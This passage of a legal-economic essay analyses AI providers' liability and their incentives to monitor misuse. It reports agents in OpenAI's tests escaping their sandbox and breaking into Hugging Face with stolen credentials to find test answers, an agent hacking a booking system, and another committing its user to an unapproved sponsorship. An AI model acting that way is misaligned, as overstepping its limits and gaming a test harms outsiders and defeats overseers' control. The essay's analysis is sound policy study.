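Dangerous users are rare, which limits how much a provider can infer from any flag. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people planning serious violence. A classifier that catches 99% of those people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would raise 990 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one flagged account in a hundred would belong to a dangerous person. These figures are invented and the assumed accuracy is generous, but any search for something rare has the same problem.

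This is why providers have people review what the software flags. It also matters legally, because a court that treated every automated flag as knowledge would be imputing knowledge on a one-in-a-hundred chance that the flag was right. That chance is much higher once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and recommended calling the police, as the plaintiffs say happened at OpenAI.

Human review is expensive, however. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. A provider with too few reviewers can either delay reviewing flagged messages or let the software act alone, which will block some innocent people.

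Providers are especially likely to block legitimate security work by mistake. If the booking site in Maria's example hired a firm to look for weak points, the firm's agent would make many of the same requests as the espionage group's. The group chose its cover story for that reason. A classifier strict enough to stop the group early would also stop some of the defenders whom Anthropic says it wants Claude to help.

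Providers knowingly apply some of the newer restrictions to people who pose no danger. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so the limit applies to historians and reporters. It is also working to apply stricter limits on weapons information to users it predicts are under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence.

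A mistaken ban can do more damage over an API than on ChatGPT, because the API account usually belongs to an agent developer. Closing it cuts off every operator who uses that developer's product, much as disconnecting a coffee shop from Cox's network would have cut off all its customers. Even a correct ban harms innocent operators if only one of them was doing anything wrong. The provider may also be unable to give the police the name of the person who typed the request, since it knows only the developer.

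OpenAI says it reviews appeals, but its safety statement doesn't include the number of appeals received or bans reversed. Newspapers report threats that a monitoring programme missed, but without these figures outsiders have little way to judge how often it blocks customers by mistake.

### What the reviewers read, and for how long

A former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's story said the job had felt like reading people's diaries for a living. If the arithmetic above is roughly right, most people whose chats reach a reviewer will have done nothing illegal, and some will be writing fiction or describing their own distress.

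Referral to the police is more serious for a user than review, because it puts the user's name in a police file. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), five of them concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and the company handed over users' identifying details even when its own security staff doubted the threats were credible. Anthropic was both the possible victim in these cases and the one deciding what to report. In Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), a consultant objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for such referrals.

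Customers can limit what a provider learns by limiting what it keeps. Zero-retention terms remove most of the stored record, and with it most of what made the two investigations possible. Claude worked for the espionage group in sessions spread over several days, and Anthropic needed the earlier ones to work out who the targets were. Under zero retention, a provider could still score each request as it arrived, but a reviewer who received an alert would have no conversation to read. The text-free safety signal that OpenAI has been testing might justify closing an account, but police could do little with it.

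How long a provider keeps logs also determines what either side can prove later. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits have Van Rootselaar's complete chat logs. If she had reached the model through an agent built on OpenAI's API, the default abuse-monitoring logs would have kept her June conversations for up to 30 days. By the time of the shooting, OpenAI might have had only its reviewers' notes, in which case nobody could have checked whether the reviewers had judged the danger correctly. Anthropic's short-lived 30-day rule would have suited a hacking campaign that unfolds over days or weeks, but logs kept under it would have expired about seven months before the shooting.

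## California v. OpenAI: agents with no third party behind them

OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge account, and Anthropic the espionage group, by monitoring their customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while the company was testing them. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. No customer was directing the agents, so OpenAI cannot present itself as an intermediary.

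### The attack and the complaint

OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack when agents built on them escaped their sandbox, a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state says about 700 agents were active for roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the platform found no effect on its other customer-facing models and applications.

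OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that its models had bypassed their isolation and compromised Hugging Face's systems, so the dispute is mostly about what it should have expected. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses the idea of a rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive steps to finish a task, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

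Bonta also objects that, during testing, OpenAI omits or removes the safeguards it builds into its public models. This doesn't by itself show wrongdoing, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But without those safeguards, only the sandbox and the people watching it protect outsiders, and according to Bonta both failed.

The state says there were other lapses. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Other alleged targets include databases of widely used code and a foreign government's health records.

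### Public nuisance and unfair competition

The state relies on two statutes. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community or a substantial number of people, such as when an obstruction closes a public road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. Because a public nuisance claim by the state seeks to remove a danger, the state does not need to show that each person at risk has already suffered a loss.

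California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Much of this part of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, and Bonta calls those assurances misleading.

He wants court orders to end the practices and the nuisance, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of profits. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every customer who read a misleading statement would produce far more. The court orders could matter more than the penalties, because they could give a judge a say in how OpenAI tests its models.

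OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) lists the steps the company says it has taken since July, including a technical report, a separate independent report and stronger safeguards. The comparison with other labs could backfire as a legal defence. American courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care but are not bound by it, and a problem every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

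### Why no intermediary role fits

The conduit and host exemptions and Section 230 all protect a service against claims over somebody else's information. Here OpenAI's staff set the task, and its model chose the steps.

The Perplexity ruling doesn't help OpenAI either, because it treated the agent's access as the user's, and OpenAI was the user of these agents. OpenAI's best argument under the federal hacking statute would be that it never intended the entry, but the state's two grounds do not depend on that statute.

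OpenAI also cannot treat the agents as the missing third party. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that under California's AB 316, a developer, modifier or user of an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system acted autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost, even without such a statute.

### If a customer had run the agents

If a security firm had run the same 700 agents on its own computers, calling OpenAI's models through the API, the firm would be the operator, and its machines would have contacted Hugging Face. Under the Perplexity reasoning, OpenAI would not have entered Hugging Face's systems. The allegations about a weak sandbox would then concern the firm, and OpenAI's promises about its internal testing would no longer matter much. The complaint would instead concern whether the model OpenAI sold had adequate safeguards and whether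 OpenAI should have noticed hundreds of agents attacking a company.

OpenAI would not become a conduit merely because a customer was involved, since its model would still have written the commands. It would probably have to rely on ordinary defences. If the firm had used a code-execution tool on OpenAI's own servers, even the allegations about the sandbox would apply almost unchanged.

Public nuisance would be harder to prove against a provider that only sold access. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against lead-paint companies that had promoted their paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to an opioid manufacturer's marketing. So a state suing over a customer's agents would probably need evidence that the provider had encouraged a dangerous use or knowingly contributed to it.

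Florida's suit against OpenAI may test how far nuisance law extends when outsiders use the model. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims of public nuisance, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. California's unfair-competition law would offer little to someone harmed by a customer's agent, because a private claimant can recover only money that the defendant obtained from them, and such a victim has usually paid the model provider nothing.

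### What a victim would have to prove

A small incident in Australia shows how the claims differ. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a user asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. It allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. If the studio or the displaced customer sued the company whose model chose those steps, the main claims would look like this:

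| Claim | What the victim must prove against the model provider | Losses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The provider owed the victim reasonable care and fell short, and this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Injury and damage to property; financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances |
| American product liability | The model is a product, it was defective when supplied, and the defect caused the harm | Injury and damage to other property |
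| EU Product Liability Directive | The product was defective and the defect caused the damage; fault is irrelevant | An individual's death or injury, and damage to private property or data |
| Public nuisance | The provider helped to create an unreasonable interference with a public right, and the victim suffered a special kind of harm from it | The victim's special harm, and a court order to remove the danger |

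### The case for negligence as the main rule

In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers today, and argues it should remain the main one. Most scholars of AI liability have preferred stricter rules, under which developers are liable for harm no matter how careful they were.

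Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability starts with misuse. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. The teaching is valuable and most pupils will use it honestly, but a developer that had to pay for every such theft would make the model a worse teacher. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for its developer to foresee or easily insure against them all, and the developer is never paid for many of the benefits society receives.

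The law professor Gabriel Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise developers whose work benefits others. Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy would not change how a company decides on a particular reply. If it had to pay whenever someone used information about a medicine's safe dose to harm themselves, it would still profit from refusing to answer. This argument is convincing for information but less so for the Australian agent, because nobody loses anything useful if a provider has a strong reason to stop its model breaking into booking systems to complete an errand. Ramakrishnan is open to some form of strict liability for certain egregious behaviour by models.

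Negligence also covers more situations, such as when a company uses a model only internally, fails to protect it from theft, or gives a dangerous model to a customer it has reason to distrust. Hugging Face, for example, could bring a negligence claim over the July attack even though OpenAI had not sold the models involved to anyone. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, expects courts to require negligence anyway if they see AI as socially useful.

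Carelessness can be hard to prove when the customer is a criminal. The victim must show that the provider's safeguards, monitoring or choice of customers fell below a reasonable standard, and courts have been cautious about such claims. They have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a valid driving licence. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers owe no duty for foreseeable misuse, but does not settle how far that duty goes. Judges will have to decide that case by case unless Congress adopts one of the proposals to bar liability for third parties' misuse.

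If the customer was innocent, as the Australian user seems to have been, the agent's behaviour is evidence of fault. Anat Lior, another law professor, compares it to a driverless car running a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would let a victim reach the jury by showing only that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. Courts already allow similar inferences in other accidents, but they would have to extend them to models.

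The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs than proving fault. Negligence law imposes a duty to prevent purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a provider's carelessness let an agent send fake invoices to small businesses, they might have no claim, because they lost only money. The Australian studio would probably have to argue that altered booking records count as damaged property, and American courts disagree on that question. Ramakrishnan would close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Until courts accept that duty, many people harmed by agents could lose their cases even if they proved carelessness.

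### Long causal chains

Yao argues that agents strain negligence law because the harm comes at the end of a long, branching series of steps. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had not chosen the sponsorship, and the developer could not have predicted it. A negligent party is normally liable only for foreseeable consequences, so Yao worries that foreseeability will become a fiction that courts apply after the fact.

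The usual reply is that a defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. On that view, a provider need not have predicted the sponsorship deal if it knew that agents sometimes commit users to things those users never approved. California's complaint illustrates how quickly providers gain such knowledge. After the Hugging Face attack, a provider cannot easily claim to be surprised that an agent hacked a system to complete its task.

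Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but says it does not show how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and others. He proposes searching the interaction log for the point where the agent left the task its user had authorised. Heyneman had authorised the outreach, but the agent never asked him to approve a sponsorship. The method works only if someone kept the log, and a model provider may have kept nothing. Dividing the blame is also less of a problem for victims, because in California each party at fault is generally liable for all of the victim's economic losses. The victim can collect from the provider and leave the companies to argue over their shares.

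Under AB 316, a provider may not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm, or that someone else was more to blame. In the Australian case, the provider could argue that the agent's developer should have made the program ask before changing anyone's booking. AB 316 would also stop the developer and the user from blaming the agent's autonomy.

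Weil also emphasises that a victim who shows that the provider skipped a safety test must then show that the test would have prevented the harm. This may be impossible with a model that nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an excessive dose of a drug, the court held that a jury may infer causation when an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain accident, and that accident then happened. Judges also tend to presume that people would have heeded a warning that a manufacturer failed to give.

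These rules suggest that long chains will make claims slower and less certain without defeating most of them. The rules help least when the victim cannot tell whose model was involved, as in the matplotlib incident. Courts once solved a similar problem for DES, a pregnancy drug, by making manufacturers pay according to their market share. But those manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, whereas one company's model may refuse a request that another's carries out.

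### Is a model a product?

American product liability could spare a victim from proving carelessness, but some of its tests require nearly the same proof. Under one common test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a reasonable alternative. Under another, a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers expect, which fits an agent that hacks a booking system without being asked to.

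Courts have not settled whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in the suit over a teenager's suicide, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for the Lyft app. A California trial court held that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims against them continue.

Even if a model is a product, a provider can argue that it supplied a sound component and that the agent's developer made it dangerous. Courts have generally refused to hold the maker of a non-defective part liable for defects in the finished product. The argument is strong when a developer has given an agent reckless instructions or removed its confirmation steps, but weak when the model itself resorts to hacking. Product liability normally follows a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not apply to the July attack.

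### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so models released earlier remain under the old rules. A company that builds an agent counts as a manufacturer. A model provider can be liable either as the manufacturer of its own software or as the maker of a defective component in someone else's.

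The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, which comes close to the rule Ramakrishnan wants American judges to create. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The provider may rebut these presumptions. It cannot reduce what it owes the victim merely because a third party also contributed to the damage, so a victim harmed by a criminal's agent would still have a claim if a defect in the model had contributed to the harm.

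The main limit is again the kind of loss. Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to private property or data, such as a family's photographs wiped by an agent. If Maria's agent deleted a restaurant's reservations, the owner would have no claim, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim either, nor could someone who lost only their place in a fitness class.

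Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. But the provider only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, and if it agreed with its customer not to keep the conversation, it may have nothing to hand over.

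## What each role does to the incentive to look for misuse

Whether looking for misuse helps or hurts a model provider depends on its legal role and on how the law treats knowledge in that role. A provider that has deleted a conversation cannot produce it in court, and one that never reviews its traffic has no ignored warning for a plaintiff to find. Several of the positions below are provisional.

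| Case or rule | Role of the company | What knowledge does | What monitoring gains or costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodigy (1995; Congress reversed the result in 1996) | Publisher, because it moderated | Nothing | Made it answerable for every post |
| Cox v. Sony (2026) | In effect a conduit | Does not create liability by itself | Costs money; warnings to customers help to rebut a claim of inducement |
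| Amazon v. Perplexity (2026, preliminary) | None, because the shopper entered the site | Nothing, under the hacking statutes | No effect on those claims |
| Bouck v. Meta (2026, later dismissed on other grounds) | Alleged co-author of the ads | Essential to aiding and abetting | Automated review can serve as proof of knowledge |
| EU host exemption | Host | Ends the exemption for an item unless the host acts promptly | The search is protected, but its findings count |
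| Munich ruling on AI Overviews (2026, interim) | Publisher of its own statements | Does not affect whose statement it is | May prevent false statements, but earns no exemption |
| Tumbler Ridge suits (undecided) | Not settled; the main claim is negligence | The plaintiffs' main evidence for a duty to warn | The company's own flag is the centre of the case |
| California v. OpenAI (undecided) | Operator of its own agents | Evidence that the attack was foreseeable | Could have limited the damage, but a record of earlier escapes helps the state |

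According to *The Unreliability of Online Review Mechanisms*, the EU's e-Commerce Directive gave platforms a reason to avoid actively monitoring for fake reviews, since they could lose the exemption by taking an active role. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act improves on this by protecting hosts that search diligently, unless they ignore what they find.

American proposals to make AI companies warn people about dangerous users raise the same problem. Lawfare discusses whether such a duty should apply to companies that "determine" that a user poses a serious danger. A company could avoid a duty worded that way by never making that determination. Fortune (2026) published the same concern, that AI companies might monitor less to avoid learning something that would trigger a duty.

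### One provider, 100 incidents

In this invented example, a provider cares only about money, and its customers cause 100 harmful incidents a year, each costing the victims $1 million. A monitoring programme would cost $10 million a year and stop 60 of the incidents. It would also flag 10 of the remaining 40, but nobody would stop those in time.

Without monitoring, the total loss is $100 million. With it, the total is $50 million, made up of $40 million in remaining harm and the $10 million programme. Society should want the programme. The provider's own bill depends on the liability rule:

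| Rule | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $10m | Don't monitor |
| Liability for everything, but only if it monitors (the Prodigy rule) | $0 | $50m | Don't monitor |
| Liability for incidents it knew about | $0 | $20m | Don't monitor |
| The same, but courts disregard what its own monitoring found | $0 | $10m | Don't monitor |
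| Strict liability (it pays however careful it was) | $100m | $50m | Monitor |
| Liability unless its monitoring was adequate, with chance p of being held liable otherwise | $100m × p | $10m | Monitor if p is above 0.1 |

Under liability for known incidents, the provider pays $10 million for the programme and another $10 million for the incidents it flagged but failed to stop. Once it is monitoring, the rule works quite well, because each flagged incident it stops in time saves it $1 million, which makes hiring more reviewers worthwhile. But the provider would spend even less if it flagged nothing, so the rule also discourages it from looking for misuse.

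A rule that disregards what a provider finds through its own monitoring removes the penalty for looking. But the provider still has to fund the monitoring, and it loses the incentive to act on a flag, because ignoring one would carry no penalty. Article 7 avoids the second problem by letting the findings count against the provider.

Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court did so where a company believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If a court applied that test to a provider that had switched off its monitoring, and held that it knew of all 100 incidents, the provider would owe $100 million instead of nothing. It would monitor if it thought the chance of such a ruling was above one in five. That estimate seems high, since a general suspicion that some customers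 are misusing the service is probably too vague to meet the test. *Operational Agency* (2026) would instead give developers whose systems are better at prediction a greater duty to monitor and act on the predictions, and a provider could not avoid that duty by choosing not to look.

In the last row of the table, a 10% risk of liability is enough to make the provider monitor, but p can fall below that because a victim's claim can fail in several ways. If one victim in four can find out which provider was involved, and one in three of those wins in court, p is about 0.08 and the provider won't monitor. Many victims would have a lower chance of success, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses. The same arithmetic underlies Justice Sotomayor's objection in Cox's case that nobody has a reason to meet the conditions of a safe harbour if p is zero.

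The threshold also depends on which harms a careless provider is liable for. A provider that loses a safe harbour may be liable for all 100 incidents. Under ordinary negligence law, it would owe damages only for harm its carelessness caused, which here is the 60 incidents that monitoring would have stopped, so it would monitor only if p were above one in six.

### When looking makes a company easier to sue

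Strict liability does best in the table because the table assumes that every victim finds the provider and wins. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, worked out what can happen when that assumption fails, in the case of companies that have to pay for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument further.

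A company that monitors its employees deters some offences, which reduces the fines it expects to pay. But monitoring also makes the authorities more likely to discover the remaining offences, for instance by demanding the company's records, which increases the fines it expects to pay. Arlen and Kraakman call these the deterrent effect and the "liability enhancement effect". In their example, five employees commit an offence if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend but the authorities detect half of the offences, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. A bigger fine doesn't help, because it raises the expected fines by the same proportion with or without monitoring.

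With the same detection rates, the result reverses for the model provider. Suppose that without monitoring, one victim in five can prove which company's model was involved. The provider then pays for 20 of 100 incidents, or $20 million. Monitoring reduces the incidents to 40, but logs and reviewers' notes allow half of the victims to prove their case, so the provider still pays $20 million in damages, plus $10 million for the programme. Doubling the damages would raise the totals to $40 million without monitoring and $50 million with it. Because the provider pays for 20 incidents either way, no level of damages would persuade it to monitor.

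Monitoring fairly clearly raises a victim's chances against the provider, though by how much in practice is unknown. Anthropic notified organisations attacked by the espionage group, and a victim learns from such a notice whose model the attackers used. Notifying victims may be the most useful thing a provider can do with its findings, but it is also the step most likely to lead to a claim.

Arlen and Kraakman separate this kind of policing from prevention, meaning measures that make an offence harder to commit but no easier to detect, such as strict controls on a company's cash. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is mostly prevention. Suppose refusal training cost the same $10 million and stopped the same 60 incidents, but left the victims' chance of proof at one in five. The provider would pay for 8 incidents instead of 20, and its total bill would fall from $20 million to $18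 million. So strict liability with weak proof could push providers to spend on refusals and spend less on logs and investigators. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because refusals can also become evidence. ChatGPT's 1,800 refusals to the Tumbler Ridge shooter are now part of the court record, and each side can use them.

### Making the bill depend on whether the company looked

A rule that excuses adequate monitoring has no liability enhancement effect, because a company that monitors adequately doesn't pay for the misuse it finds. If one victim in five can prove a case, the provider faces $20 million without monitoring and $10 million with it. It therefore monitors under this rule but not under strict liability, even though victims' chances of proving a case without monitoring are the same under both.

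Under a duty to monitor, a court has to decide what adequate monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman accept that if courts set the standard wrongly, or apply it unpredictably, companies will monitor too little or too much. They still prefer a duty as a way to get companies to monitor, since even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring and strict liability may produce none. Their other reservation is that a provider that satisfies the duty sells more access than it would if it had to cover its victims' losses. It pays $10 million and leaves them with $40 million in losses, which its prices don't include. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour making companies pay something even if they monitor properly, and much more if they don't.

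Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) reach a similar answer from pollution law in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. In their example, the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its Colorado brewery and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state, which would never have known of the violations otherwise, then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure.

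In their model, a company decides whether to investigate and whether to fix what it finds. Strict liability can't produce the right choice on both. A fine just high enough to make a company fix the problems it has found is too low to make it investigate in the first place, because an ignorant company is less likely to be caught. Investigating also exposes the company to fines for problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they cause. Negligence liability removes those fines, since leaving such problems alone is not careless, but a fine just high enough to make companies fix problems is still too low to make them investigate.

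Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine a company more if it didn't look, so that the expected fine equals the harm either way. For the model provider, this means dividing the $1 million loss by the victim's chance of proving the case. A provider that didn't monitor would pay $5 million for each proven incident, and one that did would pay $2 million. Its total bill returns to $100 million without monitoring and $50 million with it, as if every victim could sue.

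No ordinary court would award those sums, because damages normally equal the victim's loss and American courts reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than a weak monitoring programme. A legislature would have to write the multiples into a statute. An outsider may also be unable to tell how hard a company looked for misuse. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging by how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it, and whether it took corrective action, all of which outsiders can see.

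The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a version of this since 1995. The original policy waived the part of a fine based on a violation's seriousness if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Companies started to look for and disclose more violations, but the ones they reported were minor compared with those the agency's inspectors found. One reason may be that the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, so companies get no reward for disclosing them.

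### When several providers each see a part

The example so far assumes that one provider sees enough of a harmful project to recognise it. If the operators instead divide their work among three providers, one provider's $10 million programme might stop only 20 incidents on its own. The programme would still be worth having, since it would prevent $20 million in harm.

A strictly liable provider that had to pay for all the harm would still monitor, because its total cost would be $90 million with monitoring and $100 million without. But if the three providers split liability for the harm equally, a provider wouldn't monitor. It would pay for the whole programme and get back only a third of the savings, so its cost would be $36.7 million with monitoring and $33.3 million without. The result is the same even if a victim can collect everything from one company, as California generally allows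 for economic losses, as long as that company can recover the others' shares afterwards.

Negligence law creates a weaker incentive to monitor. If a court held a careless provider liable for its third of the losses from the 20 incidents that monitoring would have stopped, the provider would owe at most $6.7 million. That is less than the monitoring programme costs, so even certain liability would not make the provider monitor.

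*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents to the chain of companies behind an agent. When several parties could each reduce a harm, any party without exposure has an incentive to invest too little in reducing it. The split example suggests that partial exposure can have the same effect.

Providers could get around this by sharing what they find. If the three programmes together stopped 60 incidents again, each provider would pay $10 million for its programme and $13.3 million in damages, well below the $33.3 million it would pay if nobody monitored. But under a rule that bases liability on knowledge, an alert from one provider exposes the other two to liability, so they might reasonably prefer not to receive it.

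### Blocking the wrong customers

The figures so far leave out the harm to customers who are cut off despite doing nothing wrong, such as a security firm whose agent behaves like an attacker's. Suppose the programme wrongly blocks 1,000 customers a year. The provider loses $5,000 in profit on each, and each customer loses $20,000 because work stops or a product goes down. These losses add $25 million, bringing the programme's cost to society to $35 million. With the remaining $40 million in harm, the total is $75 million, still less than the $100 million without the programme.

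Suppose the next, stricter setting stops another 10 incidents but wrongly blocks another 1,000 customers. Under strict liability the provider saves $10 million in damages and loses $5 million in profit, so it adopts the setting. Society avoids $10 million in harm but loses $25 million, so it is worse off. The provider adopts the setting anyway because the blocked customers bear most of the cost and usually have no claim. Its contract probably lets it suspend accounts, and in the United States Section 230(c)(2) may also protect the decision.

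Without any liability, the provider errs in the opposite direction. Blocking a customer saves it no damages, and each mistaken block costs it $5,000, so it would rather leave a suspicious customer alone.

A duty to monitor adequately tends to make providers too strict, though in principle it could require only the right level of strictness. A judge hears from the victim of the one incident the provider missed, not from the thousand customers a stricter filter would have harmed. A provider that is unsure how much monitoring the law requires will also tend to do too much, because doing slightly too little could cost it tens of millions, while doing slightly too much would lose it a few customers. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes the people this affects, whose accounts a company suspends, or whose details it gives to the authorities,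 because it misread a signal.

De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024) study the same trade-off in copyright in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*. They model a platform whose filter sometimes removes lawful uploads and a copyright owner whose detection system also makes mistakes. They want copyright owners to have a reason to consider fair use before they complain. They also find that an efficient system can mean withdrawing the safe harbour from platforms that only remove material promptly after a notice. Prompt removal costs a platform little and does not improve its filter. A notice about an agent could also be wrong, and a provider that earned protection by closing accounts on request would have little reason to check it.

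How much liability is too much depends partly on whose losses count. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform with safe and harmful business customers. The platform charges a fee f and can pay to detect and remove harmful customers. If λ is the share of customers who are harmful, e the fraction of them that it catches, θ and η the chances that a harmful and a safe customer cause harm, w the damages it must pay and c(e) the cost of looking, its profit in slightly simplified notation is:

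(1 − e)λ(f − θw) + (1 − λ)(f − ηw) − c(e)

Catching more harmful customers changes only the first and last terms. For each one it removes, the platform loses the fee f and saves θw in expected damages, so it has a financial reason to look only if θw is greater than f. With no liability, w is zero, so the platform would spend money on looking and lose fees without saving anything in damages.

In Hua and Spier's model, platform liability is unnecessary if harmful customers can pay for the damage they do, because the threat of paying keeps them away. A well-known company that runs an agent in its own name is roughly in that position. A provider's liability matters most when the customer can't be made to pay, as with a hacker using a false name and a stolen card. Liability would also make the provider raise its prices, which can drive harmful customers away even if detection fails completely.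 But higher prices help only if harmful customers value the service less than honest ones do, and they will hardly deter a group that expects to steal millions.

Hua and Spier find that the best level of platform liability may be less than the harm that customers leave unpaid, because full liability can make the platform search too much. The platform ignores what harmful customers gain from its service, while their model includes those gains in social welfare. Including them makes sense when the customer is a business with a useful but risky product. Few people would count the profit from fraud or hacking as a benefit, so this argument against full liability mostly disappears in those cases.

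The risk of blocking safe customers by mistake is the better argument for limiting liability, but Hua and Spier find nearly the opposite. In their model, if the platform sometimes removes safe customers, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the lost fees already make the platform reluctant to look for misuse. That holds when the fee captures everything the service is worth to a safe customer, as it does for the single platform they study. But an agent developer may earn far more from an AI model than it pays for it, as the blocked customers do in the example above, and then the provider bears only a small part of the loss. If the developer could switch to another provider within an hour, the loss would be small for both. The case for limiting liability therefore depends on how easily blocked customers can switch, and an agent built around one company's tool formats may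 be hard to move.

### Providers that already monitor

Providers have reasons other than liability to look for misuse. Business customers avoid suppliers with a reputation for helping criminals, governments can put pressure on providers, and many of the staff care about the harm itself. The calculation in the example leaves these reasons out, so it implies that a provider with no liability should not monitor at all. Anthropic investigated the espionage group and OpenAI built a system of classifiers and reviewers, though no court had ordered either to do so.

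The example can include these reasons as a benefit. If monitoring is worth $15 million a year to the provider in trust and goodwill, a provider with no liability will monitor, because monitoring costs it only $10 million. If the provider is liable for what it knows, monitoring costs $20 million, so it stops. The liability rule can therefore discourage monitoring even when a provider has good reputational reasons to do it.

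A provider that monitors for misuse also chooses how long to keep logs, how many reviewers to hire and how quickly they must respond. Concern for its reputation may lead it to run a visible programme but not a thorough one. Arlen and Kraakman note that reputation works best when others can quickly see a company break its word. Outsiders can read a provider's safety policy, but they can't see how many flagged cases are awaiting review.

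In Hua and Spier's version of the model for online shops, buyers pay less on a platform they think is dangerous, which gives the platform its own reason to remove bad sellers. That reason is weaker if buyers can't observe the platform's efforts, and liability is then useful even when buyers understand the risks. It is weaker still for a model provider, because the person an agent harms is usually not a customer. The restaurant owner in Maria's town never chose a model provider and can't take her business elsewhere. Customers may even push providers to look less for misuse. They often ask for zero retention, and Anthropic gave way on its 30-day rule within a fortnight.

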